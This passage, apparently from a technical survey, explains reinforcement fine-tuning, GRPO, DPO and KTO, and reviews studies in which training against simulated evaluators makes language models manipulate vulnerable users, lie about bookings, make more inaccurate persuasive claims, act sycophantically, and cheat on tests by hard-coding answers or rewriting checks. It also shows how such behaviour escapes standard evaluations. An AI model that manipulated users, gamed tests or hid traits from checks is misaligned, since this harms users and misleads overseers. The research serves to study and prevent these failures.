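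When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and treated the other 98% much as before. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. The notes differ only in Mateo's character traits. In one version, he is open to feedback, and the chatbot suggests looking for the causes of his anger. In the other, he believes the chatbot is infallible, and it tells him that his staff are weak and that he should shout more often.

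The share of vulnerable users made almost no difference to how harmfully the chatbot treated them. The post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs* suggests that the number of examples matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training text mentions the city. A chatbot can likewise learn how to treat vulnerable users from a small fraction of its conversations, as long as it can identify those users.

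Ranking across users may also have helped. If the procedure ranks all of a round's conversations together, the top sixteenth, or 6.25%, become good examples. Vulnerable users account for 2% of conversations, so once the chatbot encourages them and they respond with the highest ratings, they can supply up to 32% of the good examples. Early in training, many of the bad examples would be sensible advice to these users, who dislike it, and KTO would make that advice less likely. Choosing the best of several replies to each user would not give the minority this extra weight.

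The word "gullible" in the notes might have made vulnerable users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other clues, with half of the users vulnerable. In one version, the notes mentioned only a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, faster than it had learned with the original notes. The researchers suspect that describing someone as gullible initially makes a safety-trained model more careful.

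In the hardest version, vulnerable users and other users began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Removing personal notes from the prompt therefore gives limited protection in longer conversations, and when the chatbot is unsure who is vulnerable, it also gives harmful advice to other users.

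### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers ran three public tests on the trained chatbots, in which higher scores are worse. In the first, the chatbot answers quiz questions with and without a hint about what the user believes, and the test measures how much the hint changes the answers. In the second, it comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, and the test checks whether the comments become kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the third, it completes 400 unfinished sentences, 25 times each, and the test measures how often at least one of the 25 completions is toxic.

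| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Risky advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better than the untrained one. The booking chatbot, which had learned to lie to customers, scored the same as before training. Only the political chatbot and the therapy chatbot whose users were all vulnerable became noticeably worse, and not on every test. Mixing general safety data into the therapy training lowered all three scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies.

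The tests missed the behaviour because they lacked the conditions that triggered it. Their quiz questions gave no sign that the user depended on the chatbot, and their unfinished sentences didn't involve a failed booking. In a comment on their post, one of the researchers guessed that adding the vulnerable users' character traits to the test prompts would make the scores much worse. But a developer would have to know which traits to add, and would be unlikely to think of trying red in the favourite-colour version.

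The learned behaviour carried over to new topics within the same setting, and a chatbot trained only on risky advice also lied consistently about bookings. A test can therefore miss behaviour that is quite general.

Results on manipulation don't transfer well between tests either. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, measured how six leading models behaved in tasks such as bargaining, debating and selling a product. They ranked the models on each of five tasks, and the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. Six models are too few to say much about any one pair of tasks, and none was trained for the study. But the result gives little reason to expect that a model that avoids one kind of manipulation will avoid another.

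### Selecting replies to persuade real people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested selection on real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Most of them talked with a language model that tried to move them towards a given position on a political issue. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation. In a follow-up on GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

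The researchers trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 of these conversations. It read a partial conversation and predicted how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In the second experiment, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. The third experiment used 20 candidates. This is best-of-n selection at the time of use, without training the persuading model.

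Separately, the researchers fine-tuned models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. They tested selection and fine-tuning, alone and together, on two open Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

| Method | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
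| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

Selection raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A simulated evaluator trained on people's reactions can therefore pick replies that persuade other people more effectively.

The gain was much smaller for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It was not detectable in the second experiment and was 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from.

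A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100, and claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. These ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Selection reduced the number of accurate claims by about 22 per 1,000.

Participants may not have preferred the false claims themselves. Selection also raised the number of checkable claims by 1.15 per conversation, and throughout the study, models that made more claims tended to persuade more. A model that makes more claims may well get more of them wrong. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that inaccurate ones added to the persuasive effect. If they didn't, selection can make false claims more common even when the evaluator is merely indifferent to truth, because those claims appear in replies that are persuasive for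 other reasons.

The researchers also tested this directly by telling the larger Llama model to make up information. This didn't make it more persuasive, but the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to show whether bolder lies would persuade people. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found no consistent link between manipulative techniques and success.

Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations resembles RFT with real people as the evaluators, so it is surprising that it did not increase persuasion. A likely reason is that each participant had a different conversation. Someone may change their mind a lot because the model argued well or because they had no firm opinion, and the most successful conversations include many of both kinds. The reward model, in contrast, compared 12 replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

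The improvement in accuracy probably has little to do with persuasion. Several models, including GPT-4o, produced the conversations in the first experiment, so the Llama models were partly learning to imitate other models, some of them more capable. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen conversations from the same experiment would have shown how much of the improvement came from imitation alone, but the study didn't include this comparison.

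The researchers also did not fine-tune a model on the replies that the reward model picked, which would have been RFT in the usual sense. The study therefore does not show how much of the 2.32-point gain in persuasion, or of the loss in accuracy, a model would keep after training on those replies.

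## What fine-tuning changes beyond what the evaluator selected

Training a model on selected responses changes more than the selection alone would. The model learns the features those responses share, including ones the evaluator didn't select for, and can carry them over to other prompts. If all the winning phone-case pitches are short and cheerful, the model may start to answer complaints in the same style, even though the evaluator judged only pitches.

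This happens because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Write ∇log π(y|x) for the gradient of a response, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises its log-probability fastest. A training step of size ε on response y to prompt x changes the log-probability of another response y′ to another prompt x′ by about

ε × ∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′)

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and training on one response then makes the other more likely.

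Without an evaluator, these effects should mostly cancel. The gradient averages to zero over exact samples from the model, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. Training a model on its own unfiltered samples therefore doesn't push it systematically in any direction.

Developers usually sample at a temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens. Suppose a choice between two tokens decides whether a reply is misaligned, and the model picks the misaligned token 30% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, that token appears in only 23% of samples, and under greedy decoding it never appears. If the model had picked it 70% of the time at temperature 1, those shares would be 77% and 100%. Self-training can therefore make rare behaviour rarer and common behaviour more common, even without an evaluator.

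### Training with and without selection

Africa and Mani measured how much of the change in misalignment comes from selection. They deliberately misaligned copies of seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters by fine-tuning each copy on one of four kinds of data.

For reward hacking, the data showed ways to get a high score without doing the task, such as writing code that works only on the given test cases. For sycophancy, about 20 examples showed a model confirming users' correct answers to arithmetic problems. After training on these, the model also confirmed wrong answers. Training on risky financial advice produced emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data. The fourth kind of data taught models to judge restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned the ambiance.

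Africa and Mani then trained each misaligned model further with one of seven methods from research on consistency training, which aims to make a model's outputs consistent with one another. They added two comparisons: training on the model's own responses with no selection, and ordinary rejection sampling with an outside reward model. The table gives the average change in each misalignment rate, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters.

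| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the response the model is most confident in, out of three | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| Decode in three ways, keep the one a ranking model prefers | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Keep an answer only if it agrees with one in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| Have the model revise its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
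| Have the model score its response, and train on both | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| Match outputs with and without a biasing cue in the prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 |
| Match internal activations with and without the cue | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 |
| Comparison: one greedy response per prompt, no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Comparison: keep the response an outside reward model scores highest | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

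Over the seven methods and all model sizes, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72% and sycophancy in only 25%. The restaurant-review shortcut weakened in half the runs, the rate expected by chance. Africa and Mani count 602 runs, but their tables total 682, apparently because their count includes only 80 of the 160 runs with the two matching methods. Many runs share a starting point. The 174 sycophancy runs began from at most 27 misaligned models, so they provide less evidence than 174 independent experiments would.

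When RFT used a reward model as the simulated evaluator (last row of the table), sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, while reward hacking fell in 13 and emergent misalignment in 15. Greedy self-training, which used the same four models but no evaluator, reduced reward hacking by about the same amount, so the reward model probably contributed little to that reduction.

Misalignment was nearly unrelated to score, so selection could have little effect on it. Choosing from more candidates didn't reliably reduce reward hacking further. In a test on one model, keeping the most confident response reduced reward hacking by 17% with one candidate (where there is nothing to select), 20% with four and 10% with 16.

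Sycophancy seems to be the exception. It rose slightly with the reward model and fell slightly with greedy self-training, and Africa and Mani conclude that selection and refinement cause the increase. The evidence for this is mixed. Three of the seven methods neither choose between responses nor revise them, yet average sycophancy rose by 6 to 19 points with them. For the two matching methods, Africa and Mani suggest that the models were already sycophantic and so learned to match sycophantic responses. Of the first five methods in the table, only the agreement filter raised sycophancy significantly more than greedy self-training in a direct comparison. Most of these methods also sampled at a higher temperature, which could account for some of the difference.

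The 2 runs in 20 also sound more alarming than the average rise of 1.5 points, because runs in which sycophancy stayed the same count as failures to reduce it. Greedy self-training reduced sycophancy in only 30% of its runs, even though the average went down. The misaligned models had an average sycophancy rate of 78% before this training, so some probably had little room to get worse.

The same training weakened reward hacking but preserved sycophancy. Low sampling temperatures can't explain the difference, since reward hacking started at 76%, almost as high as sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a single coherent habit of validation and praise, while reward hacking is a collection of unrelated tricks that training disrupts more easily. In support, they found that the training responses of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as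 for sycophancy.

The results also depend heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 8B became 19.8 points more sycophantic on average over the first five methods, but its instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use as a chatbot, hardly changed (−0.2 points). Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. In the models with 70 billion parameters, reward hacking did not fall in any of the 10 runs and rose by 23 points on average, although those runs came from only two misaligned models. Developers don't normally start from a deliberately misaligned model, so the size of these effects in ordinary training is unknown.

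Fine-tuning also made the models somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests, a side effect unrelated to the four kinds of misalignment. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of how fully a model complies with such requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. Higher scores mean more compliance, although one passage in Africa and Mani's appendix treats them as safer.

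### Reasoning that no evaluator saw

El and Zou kept the reasoning behind each winning message in the training data to reinforce ways of thinking that lead to success. The simulated audience never saw this reasoning, so selection affected it only indirectly. By the odds rule, a kind of reasoning becomes more common in the kept set if the messages that follow it win more often than others do. Even a filter that removed every dishonest message would not remove reasoning that considers a lie but ends in an honest message.

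Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, showed that this can matter. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it did so in 28% of its answers. They drew 10 answers per problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with a model judge and partly by hand. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these 146 examples, with the instruction to cheat removed from the prompt.

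On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often after training than before. When the training prompt kept the instruction, training on honest answers reduced cheating, as one would expect.

The reasoning in the examples is the likely cause. In half of the kept examples, the model mentions the test cases in its reasoning. In 32% it says it intends to pass them, and in 20% it points out that one is wrong. In one example, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considers adding a special case to satisfy the test, then writes the correct function. When trained without the instruction in the prompt, the model learns to think about cheating unprompted, and on some new problems it goes on to cheat.

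The same examples also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less after training on them, but still more than after training with the instruction left in. Training on the answers without the reasoning would show directly whether the reasoning is responsible, but the researchers didn't run that experiment. They tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat.

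RFT usually trains on the same prompt that produced the samples, and cheating fell under that condition. The risk arises when a developer adds something to the prompt for sampling and removes it for training. The phone-case retailer might ask for the most persuasive pitch possible to get strong candidates, then train on the plain product description. STaR similarly supplies the right answers to hard problems during sampling and removes them for training.

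### Traits of the model that wrote the examples

Training examples can also pass on a trait of the model that wrote them, even when no reader could find that trait in the examples. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment. One copy of a model, the teacher, is given a system prompt saying that it loves cats. The teacher then writes number sequences, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these examples. If the student has picked up the trait, it names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

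Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how similar the teacher and student have to be. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then measured the probability each student gave that animal. One set of experiments used Pythia, a family of small open research models. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two models had different starting weights and had been pre-trained on text in a different order, only 19% of students did so, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

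Part of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. Replacing the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A filter that looks at examples one at a time can't detect this kind of pattern, because each number is innocuous on its own.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on the previous generation's sequences after a filter had removed everything but digits and punctuation. The first fine-tuned model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and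 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These results come from only three chains, and other chains might behave differently. The researchers chose two of the three because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the filter.

The trait could also be present without appearing in a model's answers. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activations were still shifted towards those of the owl-loving teachers on every test prompt. Adding such a shift to the original model's activations made it mention owls even without the system prompt. A developer who tested only the models' answers without the default prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

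In ordinary RFT, the same model writes the examples and trains on them, so training on them passes on no new trait. The effect matters more when each round restarts from the original model, or when one model learns from another's outputs. For example, the retailer might find after three rounds that its model has become deceptive, remove every false pitch from the kept set, and train the original model on the rest. The honest pitches might still make that model somewhat deceptive. This is speculative, because these experiments tested harmless preferences, mostly for animals, and the strongest results required a very close match between teacher and student.

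Researchers also disagree about what produces the effect. Nief and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo found it when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. El and Zou used LoRA, as did Africa and Mani, so the dispute doesn't rule out the effect in their experiments.

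Africa and Mani have some evidence that which model wrote the examples also matters for misalignment, though it is hard to interpret. They took a model that had learned reward hacking and replaced half of its own training responses with those of a model of the same size that had not. The reduction in reward hacking doubled, from 19.5% to 39.0%. When the replacements came from a much larger model, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. The larger model probably wrote better answers, but if so, their quality didn't help.

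### Spread to other tasks

A model that learns to mislead shoppers might also mislead patients or voters. In 2025, Betley and colleagues coined the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. El and Zou use the term more loosely in the subtitle of *Moloch's Bargain*, to mean harmful by-products of training a model to win. They tested each model on new items from the task it had trained on, so a sales model that invents product features is emergently misaligned in their sense but not in the original one.

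Williams and colleagues found some spread when their chatbot trained on risky advice also lied about bookings, but they had used KTO rather than filtered fine-tuning. The studies of spread after filtered fine-tuning used tests and flawed scoring rules instead of simulated audiences. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024), an early example, trained a model by expert iteration on four sets of tasks that rewarded behaviour such as sycophancy, then used four other sets to test for different and more serious ways of exploiting a reward. It found that reward hacking can carry over to tasks outside the training data, although the models it used are now long out of date.

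Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, reported more dramatic spread from training on examples of harmless tricks for gaming a score. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these examples preferred less knowledgeable graders, but it also fantasized about establishing a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. The researchers assembled the examples to demonstrate reward hacking, so it was far more concentrated in their training set than in one an evaluator filtered from a model's ordinary output. Africa and Mani used the same collection to produce their reward-hacking models.

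*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic kept set. In its task, the model must combine some numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and it can edit both its solution and the program that tests it. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test so that it always reported success.

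Smaller models trained on this set hardly ever cheated at first. But when the researchers trained them further with GRPO, rewarding them for passing the tests, several began to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on more than 96% of the problems. Without the fine-tuning, six of the eight models tested, including that Qwen model, never learned to cheat under GRPO. Susceptibility varied a good deal, and Llama 3.1 8B did not cheat even after fine-tuning on the cheating examples.

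A further run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct indicates that the cheating examples were responsible, not fine-tuning in general. When the researchers removed those examples first, cheating stayed near zero throughout GRPO. The examples also seem to have determined how the model cheated. The model trained on them almost always overrode the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, whereas a smaller model that discovered cheating through GRPO alone changed the target number.

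The models also hard-coded answers to the visible tests in HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed those tests, the share that a model judge classified as cheating rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both fine-tuning and GRPO. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% after GRPO. A check of Qwen3-8B between the two stages would have found almost nothing wrong on either the original task or HumanEval.

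## How the update differs from policy gradients and preference optimization

RFT trains by gradient descent, as reinforcement learning does, but uses the evaluator's verdict differently. In RFT, the verdict decides which responses enter the training set, and all of them then count equally in the loss. In policy-gradient training, the verdict becomes a number, which can be negative, that multiplies each response's gradient. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter in methods like RFT as a step outside the optimization loop.

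Still, the two are close relatives. On average, the first step of RFT is a policy-gradient step.

### The first step

The overall acceptance rate for a prompt is Z(x) = Σ π_θ(y|x)a(x,y). The simplest policy-gradient method, an algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE, changes the weights in the direction that raises Z fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

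∇Z(x) = Σ π_θ(y|x) a(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses. A developer can estimate it by sampling responses, multiplying each one's gradient by 1 if the evaluator accepts it and by 0 if not, and averaging. Rejected responses contribute nothing, which leaves the supervised fine-tuning gradient on the accepted responses.

With many prompts, the update depends on the rule for keeping responses. If the retailer samples eight pitches per product and keeps all the accepted ones, a product with a 30% acceptance rate contributes 2.4 pitches on average, and one with a 2% rate contributes 0.16. The combined gradient then points in the same direction as REINFORCE's.

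If the retailer keeps only one accepted pitch per product, a product's influence no longer shrinks with its acceptance rate, except that some products have no accepted pitch at all. Compared with REINFORCE, each product's gradient is multiplied by

(1 − (1 − Z)ⁿ) / Z

which is 3.1 for the easier product and 7.5 for the harder one. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that averaging over each prompt's accepted responses has the same effect. It comes close to maximizing the logarithm of Z instead of Z itself. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 2% acceptance is worth as much as going from 50% to 100%.

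The methods differ after the first step. RFT keeps training on the same accepted responses, which pulls the model toward their distribution and no further. REINFORCE samples new responses from the updated model and uses them to compute a new update direction.

### What policy-gradient methods add

Most policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the average. If the shoppers accept three of eight pitches, the baseline is 0.375. Accepted pitches then get a weight of 0.625 and rejected ones −0.375, so training now makes the rejected pitches less likely.

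Subtracting a baseline from every reward doesn't change the average update direction when the samples are fresh, because the gradient of the model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples. It does make the gradient estimate less noisy. The resulting negative weights matter more when a method reuses old samples, because the gradient no longer averages to zero over those samples.

GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group of responses to the same prompt, then divides by the group's standard deviation. For accept/reject rewards, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the resulting weights. If the evaluator accepts a share Z of the group, the weight is

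√((1 − Z)/Z) for an accepted response and −√(Z/(1 − Z)) for a rejected one.

The last two columns of the table give each prompt's emphasis, which is the weight the method gives to raising that prompt's acceptance rate, relative to REINFORCE. The GRPO figures assume large groups.

| Acceptance rate | GRPO weight, accepted | GRPO weight, rejected | Emphasis, RFT keeping one of eight | Emphasis, GRPO |
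|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | −0.33 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3.00 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

GRPO mostly reinforces rare successes when 10% of responses are accepted, and mostly punishes rare failures when 90% are. The weights in a group always sum to zero. For example, if one response in ten is accepted, it gets a weight of 3 and the nine rejected responses get about −0.33 each. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) therefore writes GRPO as a contrast between the average accepted response and the average rejected one. If the evaluator accepts or rejects every response in a group, there is no contrast and the prompt has no effect.

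Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the method maximizes. Davis and Recht find that for large groups the objective is close to the arcsine of √Z. They see no particular reason to prefer this to Z or its logarithm.

The weights do matter for exploits that work on hard prompts. In the earlier example, a model bluffs in 1% of its answers, and the evaluator accepts 60% of the bluffs. It accepts 5% of the other answers to hard prompts and 80% of those to easy prompts. When RFT keeps every accepted answer, an accepted bluff counts the same on either kind of prompt. Under GRPO, its weight is about 4.1 on hard prompts and 0.5 on easy ones.

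Policy-gradient methods also resample, often after every update. When they take several steps on one batch, PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far each step can go. They stop pushing up the probability of an accepted response once it has risen by a set proportion since sampling, commonly 20%, and stop pushing down the probability of a rejected response once it has fallen far enough. In practice, they apply clipping to each token separately rather than to the whole response.

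Many versions also penalize the model for drifting from the original. They maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. RFT has no such term, but training on a finite set of kept outputs for a small number of passes limits how far the model drifts.

### Where each method ends up

Suppose the evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same response. Mroueh shows that GRPO with a drift penalty, if it fit its target exactly, would multiply the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by one factor and that of every rejected response by another. Accepted responses therefore keep their original proportions to one another. With a weak penalty, the rejected responses almost disappear, leaving the distribution that RFT aims at. If 4% of the accepted pitches contain a false claim, both methods then aim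 at a model that makes false claims in 4% of its pitches.

A simulated evaluator usually isn't that consistent, and then the methods can differ greatly in how far they shift the model. If the shoppers accept 60% of false pitches and 50% of honest ones, and 2% of the model's pitches are false at the start, extending Mroueh's formula with β set to 0.04 gives a final share of about 76% false pitches. RFT would need about 28 exact rounds to reach that share. The β value comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, although its reward was a graded score. With no drift penalty, the best policy would be to write only false pitches.

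None of these differences changes whether the update favors misaligned outputs. In policy-gradient training with a baseline, the average weight on a misaligned output is a_m − Z, which equals (1 − p)(a_m − a_o). This weight is positive exactly when the evaluator accepts misaligned outputs more often than others, which is the same condition as in the odds rule for RFT. GRPO divides the weight by a positive number, so its sign stays the same.

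### Preference optimization

El and Zou's shoppers produced a winner and a loser for each product. RFT throws the loser away, but DPO trains on both. For a winner y₊ and a loser y₋, its loss is

−log σ( β log[π_θ(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π_θ(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)] )

where π_ref is the original model and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Each logarithm measures how much likelier a response has become since training began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) explains the gradient: it raises the winner and lowers the loser, with the most force on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Without this weighting, the model can degenerate. At the start, every pair has the same weight, and pairs that the model has learned to separate then fade out.

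The loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can lower the loss while making both less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls further.

KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs only responses labeled good or bad, so the data doesn't have to come in pairs. It compares each response's change in probability with a reference level for the model as a whole, and separate settings control how much good and bad labels count. In the paper's tests, KTO matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples, so it suits feedback in which approvals are scarce.

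| Method | What happens to rejected responses | Where the responses usually come from |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Left out | The model at the start of the round |
| PPO | Made less likely if they score below what a second network, the critic, predicted | The current model |
| GRPO | Made less likely, most strongly when the rest of the group was accepted | The current model |
| DPO | Made less likely relative to the winner of the same pair | A fixed set of pairs |
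| KTO | Made less likely, with an adjustable weight and no need for a matching winner | A fixed set of labelled responses |

The last column describes common practice more than requirements. Developers can run DPO and KTO in rounds on fresh samples, as Williams and colleagues did with KTO.

### How much the differences matter in practice

*DeepSeekMath* compared RFT, which trains on a fixed set of samples from the starting model, with online RFT, which samples from the current model throughout training. On a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model, the two performed about equally at first, but online RFT did much better later. This makes sense, because the current model moves further from the starting model as training goes on. GRPO did better than both.

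Chaudhry's October 2026 study compares the two methods more carefully. He used the same counting puzzles and answer-checking program for both, and limited the main comparison to 73 puzzles that the untrained model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. To be fair to RFT, he tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for each set of puzzles, but used a single untuned recipe for GRPO. The scores come from greedy decoding on 300 new puzzles and are averaged over three training runs, except for the untrained model's score.

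| Model | All new puzzles | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3% | – |
| RFT, one round | 66.9% | −0.4 |
| RFT, three rounds | 70.1% | +2.8 |
| GRPO | 77.8% | +10.5 |

The two extra rounds closed about 30% of the gap between one-round RFT and GRPO. That figure is uncertain because re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

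GRPO's advantage was largest on hard puzzles. The untrained model solved 29% of them, the one-round RFT models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%, depending on the training puzzles. GRPO made the model more likely to solve puzzles it could already solve occasionally, but did not make new puzzles solvable. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the untrained model solved 98% at least once, slightly more than the GRPO models did.

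RFT did not catch up with GRPO when it skipped puzzles that were always or never solved. It scored 2.7 points lower than RFT trained on the full mixed set. Chaudhry had expected it to catch up, predicting that most of GRPO's advantage came from ignoring those puzzles.

Several differences could explain the remaining 70% of the gap. GRPO learns from failures, compares answers within a group and draws new samples 300 times instead of three. In the main comparison it also used a higher learning rate and more samples. The extra samples can't explain all of it, since GRPO led by 8 to 9 points on two other sets of puzzles with equal numbers of samples. The experiment doesn't separate the other causes, and it covers only one synthetic task and one small model. Chaudhry drew no conclusion from a set of much harder puzzles because GRPO's answers ran into the length limit so often.

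In April 2025, Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT, their version of RFT, scored only four points below GRPO. RAFT++, which adds PPO-style clipping and a correction for slightly outdated samples, scored 56.1% to GRPO's 56.3% without training on wrong answers. DPO, run in rounds on fresh samples, came last at 48.8%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they sampled answers differently. Xiong and colleagues sampled 1,024 problems per iteration from a pool of about 860,000 and had the current model write four answers to each. By the derivation above, filtered fine-tuning that resamples this often is close to a policy-gradient method. Chaudhry's one-round RFT instead trained for more than 1,600 steps on answers to 73 puzzles that the model had written before training. The answers he kept were also mostly to easy puzzles, while the gains from GRPO were mostly on hard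 ones. Chaudhry says his results don't contradict theirs, because he didn't test RFT that resamples at every step.

The studies also help to explain why rejected answers are useful in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then, RAFT++'s answers had become much less varied. Training only on successes concentrates probability on a few ways of answering, which leaves the evaluator with less variety to select from. Allowing larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens kept RAFT++'s answers more varied and improved its later results.

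Negative weights can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues tested a form of REINFORCE that gave right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline. On problems the model always got wrong, every sample pushed it away from what it had written. Dropping those problems improved results a lot, while dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little. They concluded that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores such problems.

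Which ingredient matters most may depend on model size. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to pick the correct program from a list of two to five. Sampling from the current model mattered most for the smallest models. For the largest, including wrong answers helped keep training stable, and DPO on answers that included reasoning performed nearly as well as GRPO with about a fifth of the compute. If this holds for simulated audiences, results from 8-billion-parameter models may not predict which method exploits an audience fastest at larger sizes.

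### Over-optimization

The experiments so far used a checker that is always right, so a higher score was always better. With an imperfect evaluator, a stronger optimizer can make the true result worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of this effect, though its models are now long out of date. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and its scores counted as the truth. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of the larger model's comparisons. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models, using either best-of-n selection or PPO, and tracked the true score.

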